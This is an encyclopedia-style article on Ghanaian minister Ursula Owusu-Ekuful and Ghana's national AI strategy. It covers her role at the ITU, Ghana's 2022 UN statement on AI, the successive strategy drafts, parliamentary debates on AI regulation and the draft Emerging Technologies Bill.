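# Ursula Owusu-Ekuful on Ghana's national AI strategy and digital policy

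## Who is Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, and what did she argue in international forums?

Ursula Owusu-Ekuful (born 1964) is a Ghanaian lawyer and New Patriotic Party politician. She was Ghana's minister for communications, later communications and digitalisation, from early 2017 to January 2025. Her ministry drafted Ghana's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), and she represented the country in international bodies where governments discuss digital technology. Abroad, she spoke of AI mainly as one of several technologies that poorer countries must not miss. She said much less about its risks. When Ghana addressed them at a United Nations panel in 2022, one of her officials gave the statement in her place.

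### Career and ministry

Owusu-Ekuful joined the Ghanaian bar in 1990 and practised for ten years at Akufo-Addo, Prempeh & Co., a firm co-founded by Nana Akufo-Addo, who later became president and appointed her minister. She also campaigned for women's rights, chiefly through the International Federation of Women Lawyers, which honoured her in 2019, and was managing consultant of a firm advising on governance and gender. She moved from law into telecommunications as managing director of Western Telecommunications (WESTEL). She entered parliament in January 2013 and sat on its communications committee before becoming minister.

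Owusu-Ekuful was the member of parliament for Ablekuma West, a seat first contested in 2012. She held it in 2016, with 34,376 of 60,558 valid votes, and again in 2020, and her term ended in January 2025. Catholic Relief Services' *Press Conference Speakers* (2024), a handout from an event in Accra, and One Giant Leap's *H.E. Mrs. Ursula Owusu-Ekuful* both wrongly give her constituency as Ablekuma Central. The two biographies also share whole sentences, so they probably come from one original and count as a single source. They are the only evidence for some of her international posts.

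The Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation (the ministry, from here on) made policy. Its job, in the description on the World Economic Forum's *Ministry of Communications, Digital Technology and Innovation of Ghana* page, was to develop national policies for affordable communications infrastructure and services. Day-to-day enforcement lay with specialised agencies:

- The National Communications Authority (NCA) regulates telecommunications, including operators' licences and the use of radio spectrum.
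- The Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces the Data Protection Act of 2012, which governs what organisations may do with personal data.
- The Cyber Security Authority (CSA), which the Cybersecurity Act of 2020 created, works to protect data and computer systems from intrusion.

Each of the three covers something that an AI system depends on, although none was set up to regulate AI specifically. In its statement to the 2022 panel, Ghana relied heavily on that connection.

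### Posts in international bodies

According to the biographies, Owusu-Ekuful had served since 2019 on the Broadband Commission, a body that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO run to promote internet access, and had co-chaired a digital economy task force of the African Union and the European Union, launched in 2018. They also list her as a leader in Partner2Connect, an ITU coalition for extending connectivity. The ITU is the UN agency for telecommunications and digital technology, and its own records document her most prominent role, as chair of its World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum in December 2021. ("ICT" stands for information and communication technologies.)

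### The 2021 policy forum

The policy forum discusses issues and adopts "opinions", non-binding texts that states agree by consensus, but it cannot make rules. The 2021 meeting was the sixth, and the first since 2013. It took place online from 16 to 18 December, with more than 400 delegates from 94 member states, according to ITU's *Report by the Chairman* (2021). Its theme was the use of new technologies for sustainable development. The ITU's governing council had listed AI as an example, along with 5G, big data, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections) and "over-the-top" services (such as messaging apps, which run over other companies' networks).

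Most of the text was already settled when delegates elected Owusu-Ekuful as chair. More than 170 experts had worked on the drafts since 2019 under an Italian chairman, Fabio Bigi, and the rules barred the forum from considering any draft opinion not raised during those preparations. Three working groups then went through the wording, and she put the results to the full meeting. The opinions are poor evidence of her personal views, so the written contributions give a better idea of Ghana's priorities.

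| Opinion | Main content | Written contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Enabling environment | Stable and transparent regulation, fewer barriers to investment, shared infrastructure | Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda jointly; Internet Society |
| 2. Affordable and secure connectivity | Spectrum, coverage maps, rural networks, protection of personal data | Brazil; Internet Society |
| 3. Digital literacy and skills | Training, school curricula, inclusion of marginalised groups | Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda jointly; Internet Society |
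| 4. New and emerging technologies | AI, 5G, big data and similar technologies as aids to development | Internet Society |
| 5. COVID-19 and future pandemics | Digital services in emergencies | Internet Society |

Ghana co-signed papers on investment and on skills, but none on Opinion 4, which dealt most directly with AI. Its working group made no changes to the opinion, which warns that developing countries run the highest risk of being left behind and calls for the responsible development and use of new technologies, "particularly AI". Opinion 4 says in general terms that states should cooperate, share good practice and adopt enabling policies, but it does not propose a test that AI systems would have to pass or a body to apply it.

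The smooth passage followed two years of argument over whether the ITU should discuss AI as a subject in its own right. One side wanted to discuss AI only "through the lens" of telecommunications, since that was the ITU's mandate. The other wanted a separate, broader discussion because the council had named AI explicitly. In its written comments, the United States of America (2019) took the first position and opposed a stand-alone section on AI in the report that would guide the forum. It also objected that an early draft recorded "consensus" on a set of AI questions on which the experts had been divided. The drafts refer to the opposing side only as "other experts", so it is not clear which states were on it, or where Ghana stood.

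Some participants wanted to go much further. The Association for Progressive Communications (2019), a civil society network, proposed asking how to keep AI from making life worse for the poor or deepening discrimination, and how policymakers could understand its "inherent, but as yet unknown, dangers".

Neither camp won outright. AI kept its own section in the final report by the ITU's secretary-general, but the questions in it became narrower. An early version asked how AI could promote sustainable development. ITU's *Proposals on Terminology* (2021), a draft from the month before the forum, shows editors rewriting the questions to cover AI "solutions and technologies that facilitate" the use of telecommunications. The words "and enhance" were still in brackets because the experts had not agreed on them. In the final report, which ITU (2021) issued on 22 November, all five AI questions use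 the longer phrase. Read strictly, they exclude software that diagnoses patients or screens welfare claims, unless it also helps people use a network. The association's questions about poverty, discrimination and unknown dangers are absent.

The word "trust" was also dropped. An earlier list of drafts on the Internet Society's *World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum (WTPF-21)* page has six opinions, including one on trust in new technologies. By December there were five, and none had "trust" in its title.

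### What she said as chair

In her opening speech, Owusu-Ekuful spoke of "new and emerging technologies" but did not mention AI by name. She dedicated the work to the "digitally excluded", the people who still did not use the internet. With poverty rising, schooling disrupted and young people short of lasting jobs, she told delegates, "these technologies can and will make a big difference in people's lives". The speech was short and ceremonial, and she gave no example to support this claim.

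She said more in an interview before the forum, ITU News' *Digital transformation from conversation to consensus* (2021). There she did name AI as one of the technologies that could move the world to a digital economy, and added that progress would come from "a mix or convergence of technologies" rather than any single one. Asked whether these technologies could help reverse the damage of the pandemic, she answered "Absolutely" and listed education, health, finance, farming and energy as fields that technology could transform.

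Her reservations were about access. Almost 3 billion people had never been online, which she attributed to poverty, patchy electricity and a lack of skills as well as missing networks. She stressed the need for content in local languages, with government services as her main example, because people have little reason to connect if nothing online is useful to them. She wanted private companies to invest and governments to create the conditions for that investment. Bias, surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation do not come up in the interview. She was not asked about them, but when invited to name the main issues before the forum, she chose inclusion.

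At the close, she described the opinions as "guidance and support" for states making policy and said the task now was to implement them (ITU, *6th World Telecommunications/ICT Policy Forum charts course*, 2021). Because the opinions were not binding, implementation was up to each government.

### Ghana's statement on AI in June 2022

Six months later the organisers of a UN panel on AI and development listed her as a speaker. The panel met on 1 June 2022 at the WSIS Forum, an annual meeting that follows up the World Summit on the Information Society. The moderator said she was travelling and had technical problems, so the ministry's director of international affairs spoke for her by video link. The live captions in ITU's *From the Lab to the Real World* (2022) do not include his name. They also contain errors, such as "echo space", evidently for "ecosystem", so the outline of his argument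 is more reliable than its exact wording. His argument counts as the ministry's position, but it is unknown how much of it Owusu-Ekuful had written or approved.

The official said Ghana had spent the previous six years working out how to use regulation and policy so that people could adopt AI without worrying about ethics and privacy. His answer was the agencies already in place: the Data Protection Commission to hold organisations to the law on personal data, another agency to oversee the infrastructure that stores the government's digital records, and the Cyber Security Authority to keep intruders out.

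Government agencies had digitised so many records that demand for analysis was growing, and Ghana was working on three strategies to meet it: one for AI (the 2023–2033 strategy), one for ethical use and one for a "national data market". In the data market, the most concrete of the three, public institutions would share data within a controlled system under common rules, and each would have trained data protection staff. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that coordinates digital policy, was helping to develop a data governance strategy for the continent.

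The official discussed AI last, as a user of all this data. He expected it to help most with public-sector decisions and said that health, education and agriculture were already adopting it, though he named no particular system. He warned that inaccurate data could lead an AI system into "dangerous decisions", and said that other countries should therefore attend to clean data as well.

This order makes sense. A government that cannot protect its records should not feed them to an algorithm, and a data protection law already in force can be applied sooner than an AI law that nobody has written. But the argument rests on the assumption that the main risks of AI lie in the data, and another speaker, Stefan Germann, head of the Swiss foundation Botnar, had just given the panel a reason to doubt that. He described a Dutch court's ruling in February 2020 against an AI system for detecting welfare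 fraud, which had been aimed at poor and vulnerable people. Perfectly accurate records would not have solved that problem, because the objection was to whom the state chose to watch. Ghana's official also hoped that AI would help to eliminate fraud, and he wanted agencies to pool their data, but he did not say who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable. Microsoft's representative, Jean-Yves Art, had argued that regulators were needed for exactly this decision, because the same facial recognition software can be used to reunite refugee families or to track political opponents.

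The official also hoped that the next Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest decision-making body, would pass a resolution on AI, which the previous one had failed to do. The conference opened in Bucharest that September, and Owusu-Ekuful presented the policy forum's results there on the 28th, Graphic Online (2022) reported. The conference adopted Resolution 214 on AI. Its title, given in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), again ties AI to telecommunications, but ITU describes the resolution as the guide for an AI programme with more than 470 standards published or in development. Ghana's role in the negotiations is unclear.

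### The thin record of 2023 and 2024

Ursula Owusu-Ekuful's international remarks on AI after Bucharest are hard to find. The biographies list 2023 speeches at the Transform Africa Summit, the first Berlin Global Dialogue, and a UN conference on digital technology and the development goals, but no text of these speeches has turned up.

The summit is the most regrettable gap, since AI was a prominent theme there. It met at Victoria Falls from 26 to 28 April 2023, the dates given on the *Opening Address* (2023) by Zimbabwe's president, Mnangagwa. Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda and chair of Smart Africa's board, urged African leaders to adopt AI quickly and "make it work for us", according to the Embassy of Rwanda in Zimbabwe's *Make Artificial Intelligence work for Africa*. Owusu-Ekuful had expressed a similar sentiment in 2021. By the time of the summit, Smart Africa and a German development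 programme had also supported Ghana's own AI strategy, according to the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation's *Ghana National AI Strategy*.

The African Union was drawing up an AI strategy for the continent in the same period. Communications ministers endorsed it unanimously in June 2024, as the African Union announced in *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Union's Executive Council adopted it at a session in Accra, Ghana's capital, on 18 and 19 July, according to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). Owusu-Ekuful was still minister, but no statement by her on the strategy has been found. Records of other UN meetings from these two years may contain one.

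## What did the AI strategy drafted under her propose, and what became of it?

The drafting was about half done when the ministry's official told the UN panel in June 2022 that Ghana was working on an AI strategy. A steering committee had settled the mission and vision at a workshop in March, and consultations with public bodies ran from May to October. The Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation led the work through the Data Protection Commission, with support from Smart Africa and from FAIR Forward, an AI programme run by Germany's development agency, GIZ. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, facilitated the process. The team held four workshops with officials and interviewed about 40 people from government, universities, companies and civil society.

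It is hard to judge how much of the text is Owusu-Ekuful's own. The acknowledgements commend her for "providing resources" and championing AI, but credit Patricia Adusei-Poku, head of the Data Protection Commission, with mobilising people and keeping the project staffed. It is safest to treat the 2023–2033 strategy as a ministry document that she sponsored and later defended.

### What the 2023–2033 strategy proposed

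The drafters wanted Ghana to be "an African AI hub" by 2033. They made 31 recommendations under eight "pillars" and attached an action plan with a start date for each.

| Pillar | Main proposals | Dates in the action plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Education and training | Yearly survey of missing skills; "AI Ready Ghana", to train over 1,000,000 young people by 2033; courses for teachers | 2023 |
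| 2. Jobs for young people | Remote work and internships; fellowships; tax incentives for start-ups | 2024 |
| 3. Infrastructure and inclusion | National data centres; cheaper cloud computing for start-ups | 2023–2024 |
| 4. Data access and governance | Enforcement of existing data laws; ethical guidance for developers; open government data | 2023–2024 |
| 5. AI community | Online directory and meetings; innovation hubs outside Accra | 2023–2024 |
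| 6. Adoption in key sectors | Five pilot projects; review of copyright and patent law | 2023–2024 |
| 7. Applied research | Centre for language technology; research on farming and forestry in a changing climate | 2025 |
| 8. Public sector | Training for civil servants; government contracts open to start-ups; rewards for officials who use AI well | 2023–2025 |

The strategy's chapter on risks is more thorough than anything Owusu-Ekuful is known to have said abroad. It covers foreign systems that work badly on Ghanaian data, surveillance of citizens, faked audio and video, and decisions that nobody can explain or audit. The proposed remedies are much weaker. The government would enforce existing data protection and cybersecurity laws and give developers guidance and free self-assessment tools. None of the 31 recommendations would require a developer to test a system before using it on the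 public.

The strategy's main text has no budget. A proposed Responsible AI Office was to draw one up. The government was to create this "independent, well-resourced" body in the first year. The Data Protection Commission would host the office at first, and the office might become a full commission after a three-year evaluation. It would also coordinate ministries, companies and universities, review progress every quarter and, ideally, publish its work on a website. Seven of the 31 recommendations, including the five pilot projects, listed the office first among those responsible.

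The drafters also gave the office the job of "championing" AI. Because the office would both promote AI and measure the results, it would have a reason to count every new use as a success, and the drafters suggested no outside check on it. They did foresee that the plan might stall. Their list of threats begins with a lack of coordination and investment in carrying out the strategy and ends with the short life of projects funded by foreign donors.

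### The speech to the communication workers

In June 2024 the Communication Workers Union met in Ho, in eastern Ghana, to discuss how AI would affect work. Someone read a speech on Owusu-Ekuful's behalf. According to Akumatey's Ghana News Agency report, *National AI Strategy will build competitiveness for global digital market*, the speech presented the eight pillars as a way to build the skills and conditions Ghana needed to compete in that market. The government would buy AI to improve public services, and its purchases would create demand for the technology.

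On the risks, the speech mentioned that an ethical framework for AI now existed. This may refer to guidelines the Data Protection Commission had been preparing with UN Global Pulse, a UN data initiative, but the report gives no details. On jobs, the minister said the union should think hard about retraining its members.

The union wanted more than that. Its general secretary, Joseph Yao Hotor, counted hundreds of job cuts at large communications and media companies. He told the conference that the union supported technological progress but "strongly objects to the introduction of technologies that would result in job loss". Taken literally, that would rule out most automation, and Akumatey gives no evidence that AI caused the cuts. But the underlying complaint is reasonable, because employers choose the technology and keep the savings while workers lose their wages.

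Retraining meets only part of this complaint. A technician whose job disappears needs new skills, and a union can help its members find courses, but the speech left the union to organise the retraining and the 2023–2033 strategy offered little help. Most of the planned training was for pupils, students, teachers and civil servants. The closest provision for a telephone company's employees was a set of short courses for people entering AI, a field in which the strategy described job opportunities as "currently limited". The strategy offered workers no notice of automation, no say in it and no income while they retrained. Its acknowledgements name Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among those consulted but no trade union, although the list is not exhaustive.

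### Was the strategy ever in force?

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of the strategy by Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation and lists it as "enacted" on 1 October 2023. That status is almost certainly wrong, because the entry cites no decision by cabinet or parliament and gives the same date for the strategy's proposal.

In June 2023 Owusu-Ekuful said that the strategy still had to pass cabinet. Penplusbytes (2024), a Ghanaian non-profit concerned with technology and governance, noted that the drafters had delivered the text in October 2022 and that, about 17 months later, it was reportedly still waiting for cabinet approval. An internet search in early January 2024 had found no copy, even on the ministry's website. The government announced cabinet approval only in 2026, under her successor, Samuel Nartey George, so the strategy appears to have remained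 a draft for as long as she was minister. Even with approval, a strategy is a statement of policy and does not bind companies or citizens as an act of parliament does.

Published sources can easily cause this confusion. The Penplusbytes brief that reported the delay also included Ghana among the African countries that had "adopted" a strategy by 2023. OECD.AI's *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2023–2033* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, lists the Responsible AI Office as an existing mechanism for monitoring implementation. A Ghanaian official added the entry on 22 April 2026, two days before the president launched a different version of the strategy.

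### The 2025 revision

The ministry, renamed after the change of government, consulted again in 2025. Britain's foreign ministry, the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, and MinoHealth AI Labs, a Ghanaian company, joined the supporters. The result, the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), is dated December of that year. Its methods chapter still describes the 2022 interviews and workshops and gives no dates or participants for the later round, so it is unclear who asked for the new material.

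The later version keeps most of the old text. It repeats the first version's figures for 4G coverage (41% in rural areas, 88% in towns), and in one place the heading "Ghana 2035" appears above a vision for 2033. The additions are mostly about money and targets.

| | 2023–2033 strategy | 2025–2035 strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | Use AI for inclusive growth and better lives; lead in Africa | The same, but the executive summary adds "AGI" |
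| Pillars | Eight | The same eight |
| Recommendations | 31 | 73, some of them repeated |
| Oversight body | Responsible AI Office | Responsible AI Authority |
| Funding | No budget in the main text | National AI Fund of 5 billion cedis for 2025–2030, then 15 billion for 2030–2035 |
| Training | Over 1,000,000 young people by 2033 | The same, plus 10,000 AI researchers by 2033 |
| Displaced workers | General courses | Retraining programmes that name them as a target group |

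The ministry now wants a private Ghanaian laboratory to compete in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The retraining programmes are a better answer to the communication workers than they got in 2024, though the recommendation still gives workers no say over what employers introduce.

Some of the new targets are not credible. The ministry wants Ghana to have computing capacity of 10²¹ operations a second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵, so the first target would take roughly a million of them. At around $30,000 each, they would cost $30 billion. The electricity target is stranger still. The ministry wants capacity to grow every year by between half an order of magnitude, which is slightly more than a tripling, and a full one. Even the lower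 rate would multiply Ghana's supply 10,000 times in eight years, well beyond what the whole world can now generate.

President John Mahama launched the 2025–2035 strategy in Accra on 24 April 2026. According to Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations (2026), Mahama promised an approach that would add to what people can do rather than replace them, and said the government had begun AI training for ministers and was introducing performance indicators for public bodies. George said the National Information Technology Agency, the Data Protection Commission and the Cyber Security Authority would support implementation. The ministry's account of the launch does not mention the Responsible AI Authority.

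### From Office to Authority

That omission is odd, because the strategy gives the Authority the leading role. Its chapter on the Authority is nearly identical to the one about the old Office, and the foreign models are the same. Like the Office, the Authority is to open in the first year, with the Data Protection Commission as its incubator, and may become a commission after three years. The six initial duties have changed only slightly, mainly to include UNESCO's readiness assessment, which measures how prepared a country is to use AI ethically. Ghana was still carrying out that assessment.

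The renamed body would still coordinate, promote and monitor. Nothing in its description lets it inspect or stop an AI system, although its new name suggests a regulator like the National Communications Authority or the Cyber Security Authority. Elsewhere in the document, the ministry recommends a National AI Office to oversee policy, implementation and coordination between ministries, which is largely the renamed body's job. The draft Emerging Technologies Bill would create another agency to set rules on ethics and safety.

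The 2022 draft set a one-year deadline for creating this body, and four years later it was again due within a year. Counting from the launch, the new deadline is April 2027, and there is no public evidence that the Authority had opened by late 2026. The delay has also affected the rest of the plan. The new action plan moves the first skills survey and the start of "AI Ready Ghana" from 2023 to 2025 but keeps 2033 as the date for training a million young people.

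### Criticism and progress in late 2026

Penplusbytes had asked the previous government for a progress report on the Office and a role for civil society in overseeing the work. Since the launch, critics have made much the same point about execution. Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng argued in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026) that African strategies must move beyond adoption, and opened with a Ghanaian case. In February 2026, two months before the launch, the customs service began using software called Publican AI at the port of Tema to flag suspicious import declarations. Customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, though the software may not account for the whole rise. Ghana was clearly able to start using AI without a strategy, but it lacked someone accountable for the results.

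*Ghana's AI Strategy Needs a Human Decision Ledger Before It Scales* (2026), an opinion piece in The Ghanaian Chronicle, called for human responsibility to be visible whenever AI shapes an important decision. *Ghana's AI strategy left out the power sector* (2026), by an energy engineer who also advises UNESCO, works through an example. Private operators are due to take over parts of the state electricity company's operations in 2027, and they may use software to detect stolen power. A false alarm could cut off a family's electricity. The engineer wants a trained officer to confirm every flag, customers to be able to appeal for free, and the regulator to have the right to audit the software. The title overstates the omission, since the strategy lists energy as a target sector, but the strategy's booklet of examples has none for energy. The proposed safeguards would be useful in any sector.

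The government has acknowledged the doubts, and in July 2026 it promised a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026). The target of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Ghanaian data by 2030, for example, will need such milestones. NewsGhana's *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs Clean Business Data First* points out that meeting this target depends on businesses keeping cleaner records than many do now.

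The government has begun to announce funding. At a forum in Accra on 21 October 2026, George outlined $250 million for infrastructure and computing and $20 million to start the AI fund, according to Adom Online's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026). The $250 million is less than 1% of the rough price of the 2027 computing target, a gap too large for newer, better-value chips to close. The $20 million would equal the promised 5 billion cedis only at 250 cedis to the dollar, many times the real exchange rate.

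George also said that analysts in ministers' offices were putting classified papers into ChatGPT and Claude, and called this "a critical national risk". To address this, the government was developing its own language model, GhanaChat, which the 2025–2035 strategy would require every agency to use. George conceded that GhanaChat would "definitely not" match the foreign systems at first, which gives officials a reason to keep using those.

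The computing centre is also at an early stage. In October George expected the first phase within two years and said that procurement was under way, according to The Independent Ghana's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026). On 2 November he announced that work had begun, according to Fantevi's *Ghana Begins Work on National AI Computing Centre* (2026). Ten days later the finance minister, Cassiel Ato Forson, presented a budget that proposed $300 million for 2027 and 2028, according to B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026). That money has to pay for both a National AI Centre and upgrading rural mobile networks from 2G to 4G, though some headlines assigned all of it to the centre. The centre would offer shared computing, secure data facilities, model testing and training, according to Adom Online's *2027 Budget* (2026). It is unclear how much of the $300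 million is for the centre, or whether the sum includes the $250 million that George had outlined. The strategy drafted under Owusu-Ekuful had scheduled its work on national data centres for 2023.

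## How did she want AI to be regulated?

The 2023–2033 strategy proposed no AI law, but in June 2023, eight months after the drafters delivered it, Owusu-Ekuful told parliament that regulation was coming. She never set out a full scheme. Her short remarks suggest she wanted rules on how people use AI, with an existing regulator writing some of them and a human making the final decision. The government has since drafted a bill under her successor.

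### The debate of June 2023

Haruna Iddrisu, an opposition MP and former communications minister, opened the debate. In *AI deployment in Ghana* (2023), the text of his statement, he said Ghana had no strategy, law or ethical guidelines for AI. A draft strategy did exist, but cabinet had not approved it. He cited a warning, issued barely a week earlier by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that AI might cause human extinction, and added that some people thought such fears overblown. He also worried about "digital colonisation" and about mistakes, and asked, without answering, "Who bears criminal liability for machine error?" His main proposal was an AI council to coordinate a national strategy. It would sit under the vice-president or the communications minister and have members from the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, the interior and higher education.

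Iddrisu argued that ethical principles and existing laws were not enough, because nobody yet understood the risks. A year earlier, the ministry had told the UN panel roughly the opposite, relying on existing laws and agencies. Another MP, Charles Agbeve, asked whether Ghanaian law protected musicians from people who used AI to imitate their songs.

Owusu-Ekuful said plans for a legal framework were far advanced, MyJoyOnline reported. She said the National Communications Authority would get help developing "regulatory mechanisms to address new and emerging technologies" under the Ghana Digital Acceleration Policy, because there were "regulatory and legal gaps". She was probably referring to the World Bank-funded project of nearly the same name.

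Admitting to legal gaps went further than the ministry's UN statement, but the NCA was an odd choice to fill them. A firm that builds a medical chatbot or a credit-scoring system needs no telecoms licence or radio spectrum, so the NCA has little power over it. Parliament would have had to give the NCA new powers, and there is no sign that she asked for them.

It is also unclear what she was promising MPs. "Legal framework" is the reporter's phrase. In her quoted words, she offered to bring "this document and our strategy" to parliament once cabinet had passed them. Seven months later she described the papers on their way to cabinet as a draft AI policy and ethical guidelines. There was probably no bill in 2023.

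It is also unclear who she meant by "they" when she said, "They are scared at the potential damage it can cause", because the quotation does not include what she said before it. AI developers are the most likely. Iddrisu had cited company heads, and the information minister, Kojo Oppong Nkrumah, told the same debate that "those who worked on AI" were beginning to worry, according to *Parliament discusses Artificial Intelligence*, a report on his website. She could also have meant people her ministry had consulted.

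The debate almost certainly took place on Wednesday 7 June 2023. That date appears in the text of Iddrisu's statement, in the report on Oppong Nkrumah's website and in Gadafi (2023), *We need to initiate measures to guide development and use of AI*. MyJoyOnline dates Owusu-Ekuful's reply to a Thursday, which would be 8 June. No official transcript has been found to confirm the date, and the first page of the Parliament of Ghana's *Hansard* list has entries for 6 and 8 June but none for 7 June.

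### Objections from Tamale

Some young technologists in Tamale, the northern city where Iddrisu has his constituency, thought plans to regulate AI were premature. They were using AI to translate English articles into local languages when Suuk and Mwakideu interviewed them for *Ghana debates regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). "It is backward thinking," said one of them, Mohammed Kamaldeen Fuseini. He complained that other countries were advancing in AI while Ghana was planning regulations that would "tie down" the technology.

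Arnold Mashud Abukari, an IT expert in the same city, disagreed that the possibility of error was a good reason to restrict AI. He said that people also make mistakes, and that developers test their algorithms in simulations before anyone uses them. He wanted the government to prepare students for the jobs that AI would create.

Abukari's reply misses Iddrisu's point. The law already has ways to decide who is responsible when a doctor or a driver makes a mistake. Iddrisu was asking who is responsible when the mistake comes from software. Better testing would make such mistakes rarer, but it wouldn't answer that question. Fuseini has the stronger case. A few people translating articles can do little harm, and even a little paperwork could stop their work. That is a good argument against regulating every developer alike, but not against rules for a hospital or a bank.

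Answering a question at the University of Ghana's New Year School in January 2024, Owusu-Ekuful said "AI is not the problem, rather the use of it", according to Graphic Online's *Govt develops policy to regulate Artificial Intelligence*. She said AI had been around for years, for example in aircraft autopilots, and the new worry was about uses of systems like ChatGPT that might seem antisocial. She said the country needed rules "to ensure that everybody conforms".

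The autopilot is a poor example for her purpose, because aviation authorities make the manufacturer prove that it works before it flies, as well as telling pilots to use it responsibly. Rules that cover only use would miss a faulty credit-scoring system, which can turn down the wrong people even when a lender uses it exactly as its maker intended.

### Diagnosis first

On 30 September 2024 the ministry and UNESCO launched the readiness assessment in Accra. At the launch Owusu-Ekuful said Ghana had taken a "careful diagnostic approach" to cybersecurity and that the same approach would serve it well with AI, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communications (2024). The ministry's account gives no details of the cybersecurity diagnosis. She also expected AI to affect every part of life within five years and warned that people without broadband would be left behind.

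It is sensible to find out what is wrong before legislating, but her ministry had finished its strategy two years before the assessment began, although workshops and interviews had informed the text. No results from the 2024 launch have turned up. After the change of government, UNESCO and the ministry launched the assessment again on 27 November 2025 (Acquah, 2025, *Ghana, UNESCO launch ethical AI readiness assessment*). An official read out Samuel Nartey George's speech. The results would inform the national AI strategy, according to *Ghana launches UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment Methodology to promote ethical AI deployment* (Ghana's Ministry of Communication, 2025).

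The assessment's findings can hardly have shaped the revised strategy, which is dated December 2025. The ministry held its first consultation on the assessment on 5 March 2026. Ntow (2026) reported in *Ghana to leverage AI to deliver quality public service* that the workshop to validate the findings took place on 31 March. President Mahama launched the strategy less than four weeks later.

The final report does not appear to be public, but Jerry John Kponyo, a professor at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, presented the main draft findings to academics on 11 March. According to Ghana's Ministry of Communication's *Stakeholder consultation on UNESCO AI readiness assessment held today* (2026), he said Ghana had made progress in digital adoption but lacked binding rules specific to AI and comprehensive frameworks for governing data. The lack of data frameworks is more awkward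 for Owusu-Ekuful's ministry, because its case at the UN in 2022 had rested on data protection.

At the 2024 launch, she stated one other principle: "The final decision always rests with the human, not the machine." This is wrong as a description of how AI works, because software can refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application. Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012 already covers such cases. B&P Associates' *Responsible AI Use In Ghana* (2025) explains that the Act lets people demand in writing that no decision significantly affecting them rest solely on automated processing. If an organisation does make such a decision, it must tell the person promptly, and the person can ask for a review.

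Her principle makes more sense as a proposal to go further and put a human in charge from the start. Even then, an official who has to approve 500 automated recommendations a day will probably approve nearly all of them. To review them properly, the official would need time, the reasons behind each recommendation, and the authority to overrule it.

### How far the cybersecurity comparison goes

The Cybersecurity Act of 2020 is a useful test of her comparison because it shows what Ghana did after its earlier diagnosis. It gave special duties to the owners of "critical information infrastructure", the computer systems essential to national security or to people's economic and social well-being. These owners must report an incident within 24 hours of detecting it, even if the attack failed. B&P Associates says the penalty for not reporting is between 3,000 and 120,000 cedis. Other institutions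 must also report within 24 hours or face a penalty of up to 60,000 cedis.

The reports go to response teams for each sector. The Bank of Ghana runs the team for finance, the NCA runs the one for telecommunications, and the National Information Technology Agency runs the one for government systems. The Act also requires companies that sell cybersecurity services to hold a licence, and it lets investigators ask the High Court for warrants to intercept communications.

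Some of this would carry over well to AI. The central bank understands lending better than a general AI agency would, so it makes sense for it to oversee AI in banks. Stricter duties for the most important systems would also answer Fuseini's complaint, because they would cover a hospital's diagnostic software but not a translation project. If someone hacks an AI system, the existing duty to report applies.

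Licensing would be harder to justify. Requiring a licence of everyone who builds AI tools would burden small groups like the one in Tamale most, and foreign companies would still supply much of the AI that Ghanaians use. Interception powers, which help the police catch criminals, would not help a rejected borrower find out how a bank's software had scored the application. A regulator needs access to the system's records and test results to establish that.

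The biggest difference is that a bank hit by a cyberattack is a victim and shares the regulator's interest in stopping the attacker, while a bank whose software unfairly rejects women is causing the harm itself, may profit from it, and may not want to look for it. There may also be no break-in to detect and no obvious moment from which to count 24 hours. A reporting system built for cyberattacks would miss many such cases unless somebody also had the power to look for them.

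There is little evidence on how well the Act works. In June 2025 the MP Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings told parliament that she had repeatedly had to report fake social media accounts to the Cyber Security Authority and the police, despite having verified accounts. She largely blamed slow responses from platforms (Agyeman-Rawlings, 2025). This is one person's experience, and it concerns impersonation more than attacks on infrastructure. But Ghana would face the same difficulty with AI, since its regulators would often depend on foreign companies to cooperate.

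### The Emerging Technologies Bill

Owusu-Ekuful spoke of a policy, guidelines and rules that the NCA would develop. She is not known to have proposed an Emerging Technologies Bill by name. That bill came from George, who had also spoken in the 2023 debate, as an opposition MP.

The draft *Emerging Technologies Bill, 2025* (2025) from Ghana's Ministry of Communication would set up an Emerging Technologies Agency with divisions for AI, blockchain, the Internet of Things, cloud technology and quantum computing. The agency would promote these technologies, and it could also issue regulations and directives and mediate disputes. Its listed powers do not include inspecting an AI system or ordering anyone to switch one off.

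The agency would not be very independent either. The president would appoint its chief executive and could remove board members by letter, and the minister could give the board directives on policy. The ministry, the Data Protection Commission and industry would each have a seat on the board, but the NCA, the Cyber Security Authority and consumers would not.

Enforcement would go to existing regulators until the minister decided otherwise. These are the main rules, with the regulators that the drafters evidently intended:

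| Subject | Draft rule | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | No use of technology to undermine elections or democratic institutions | Electoral Commission |
| Discrimination | No use that perpetuates bias | Commission on Human Rights and Administrative Justice; labour authorities |
| Transparency | Adequate oversight; identification of machine-made content | National Information Technology Agency |
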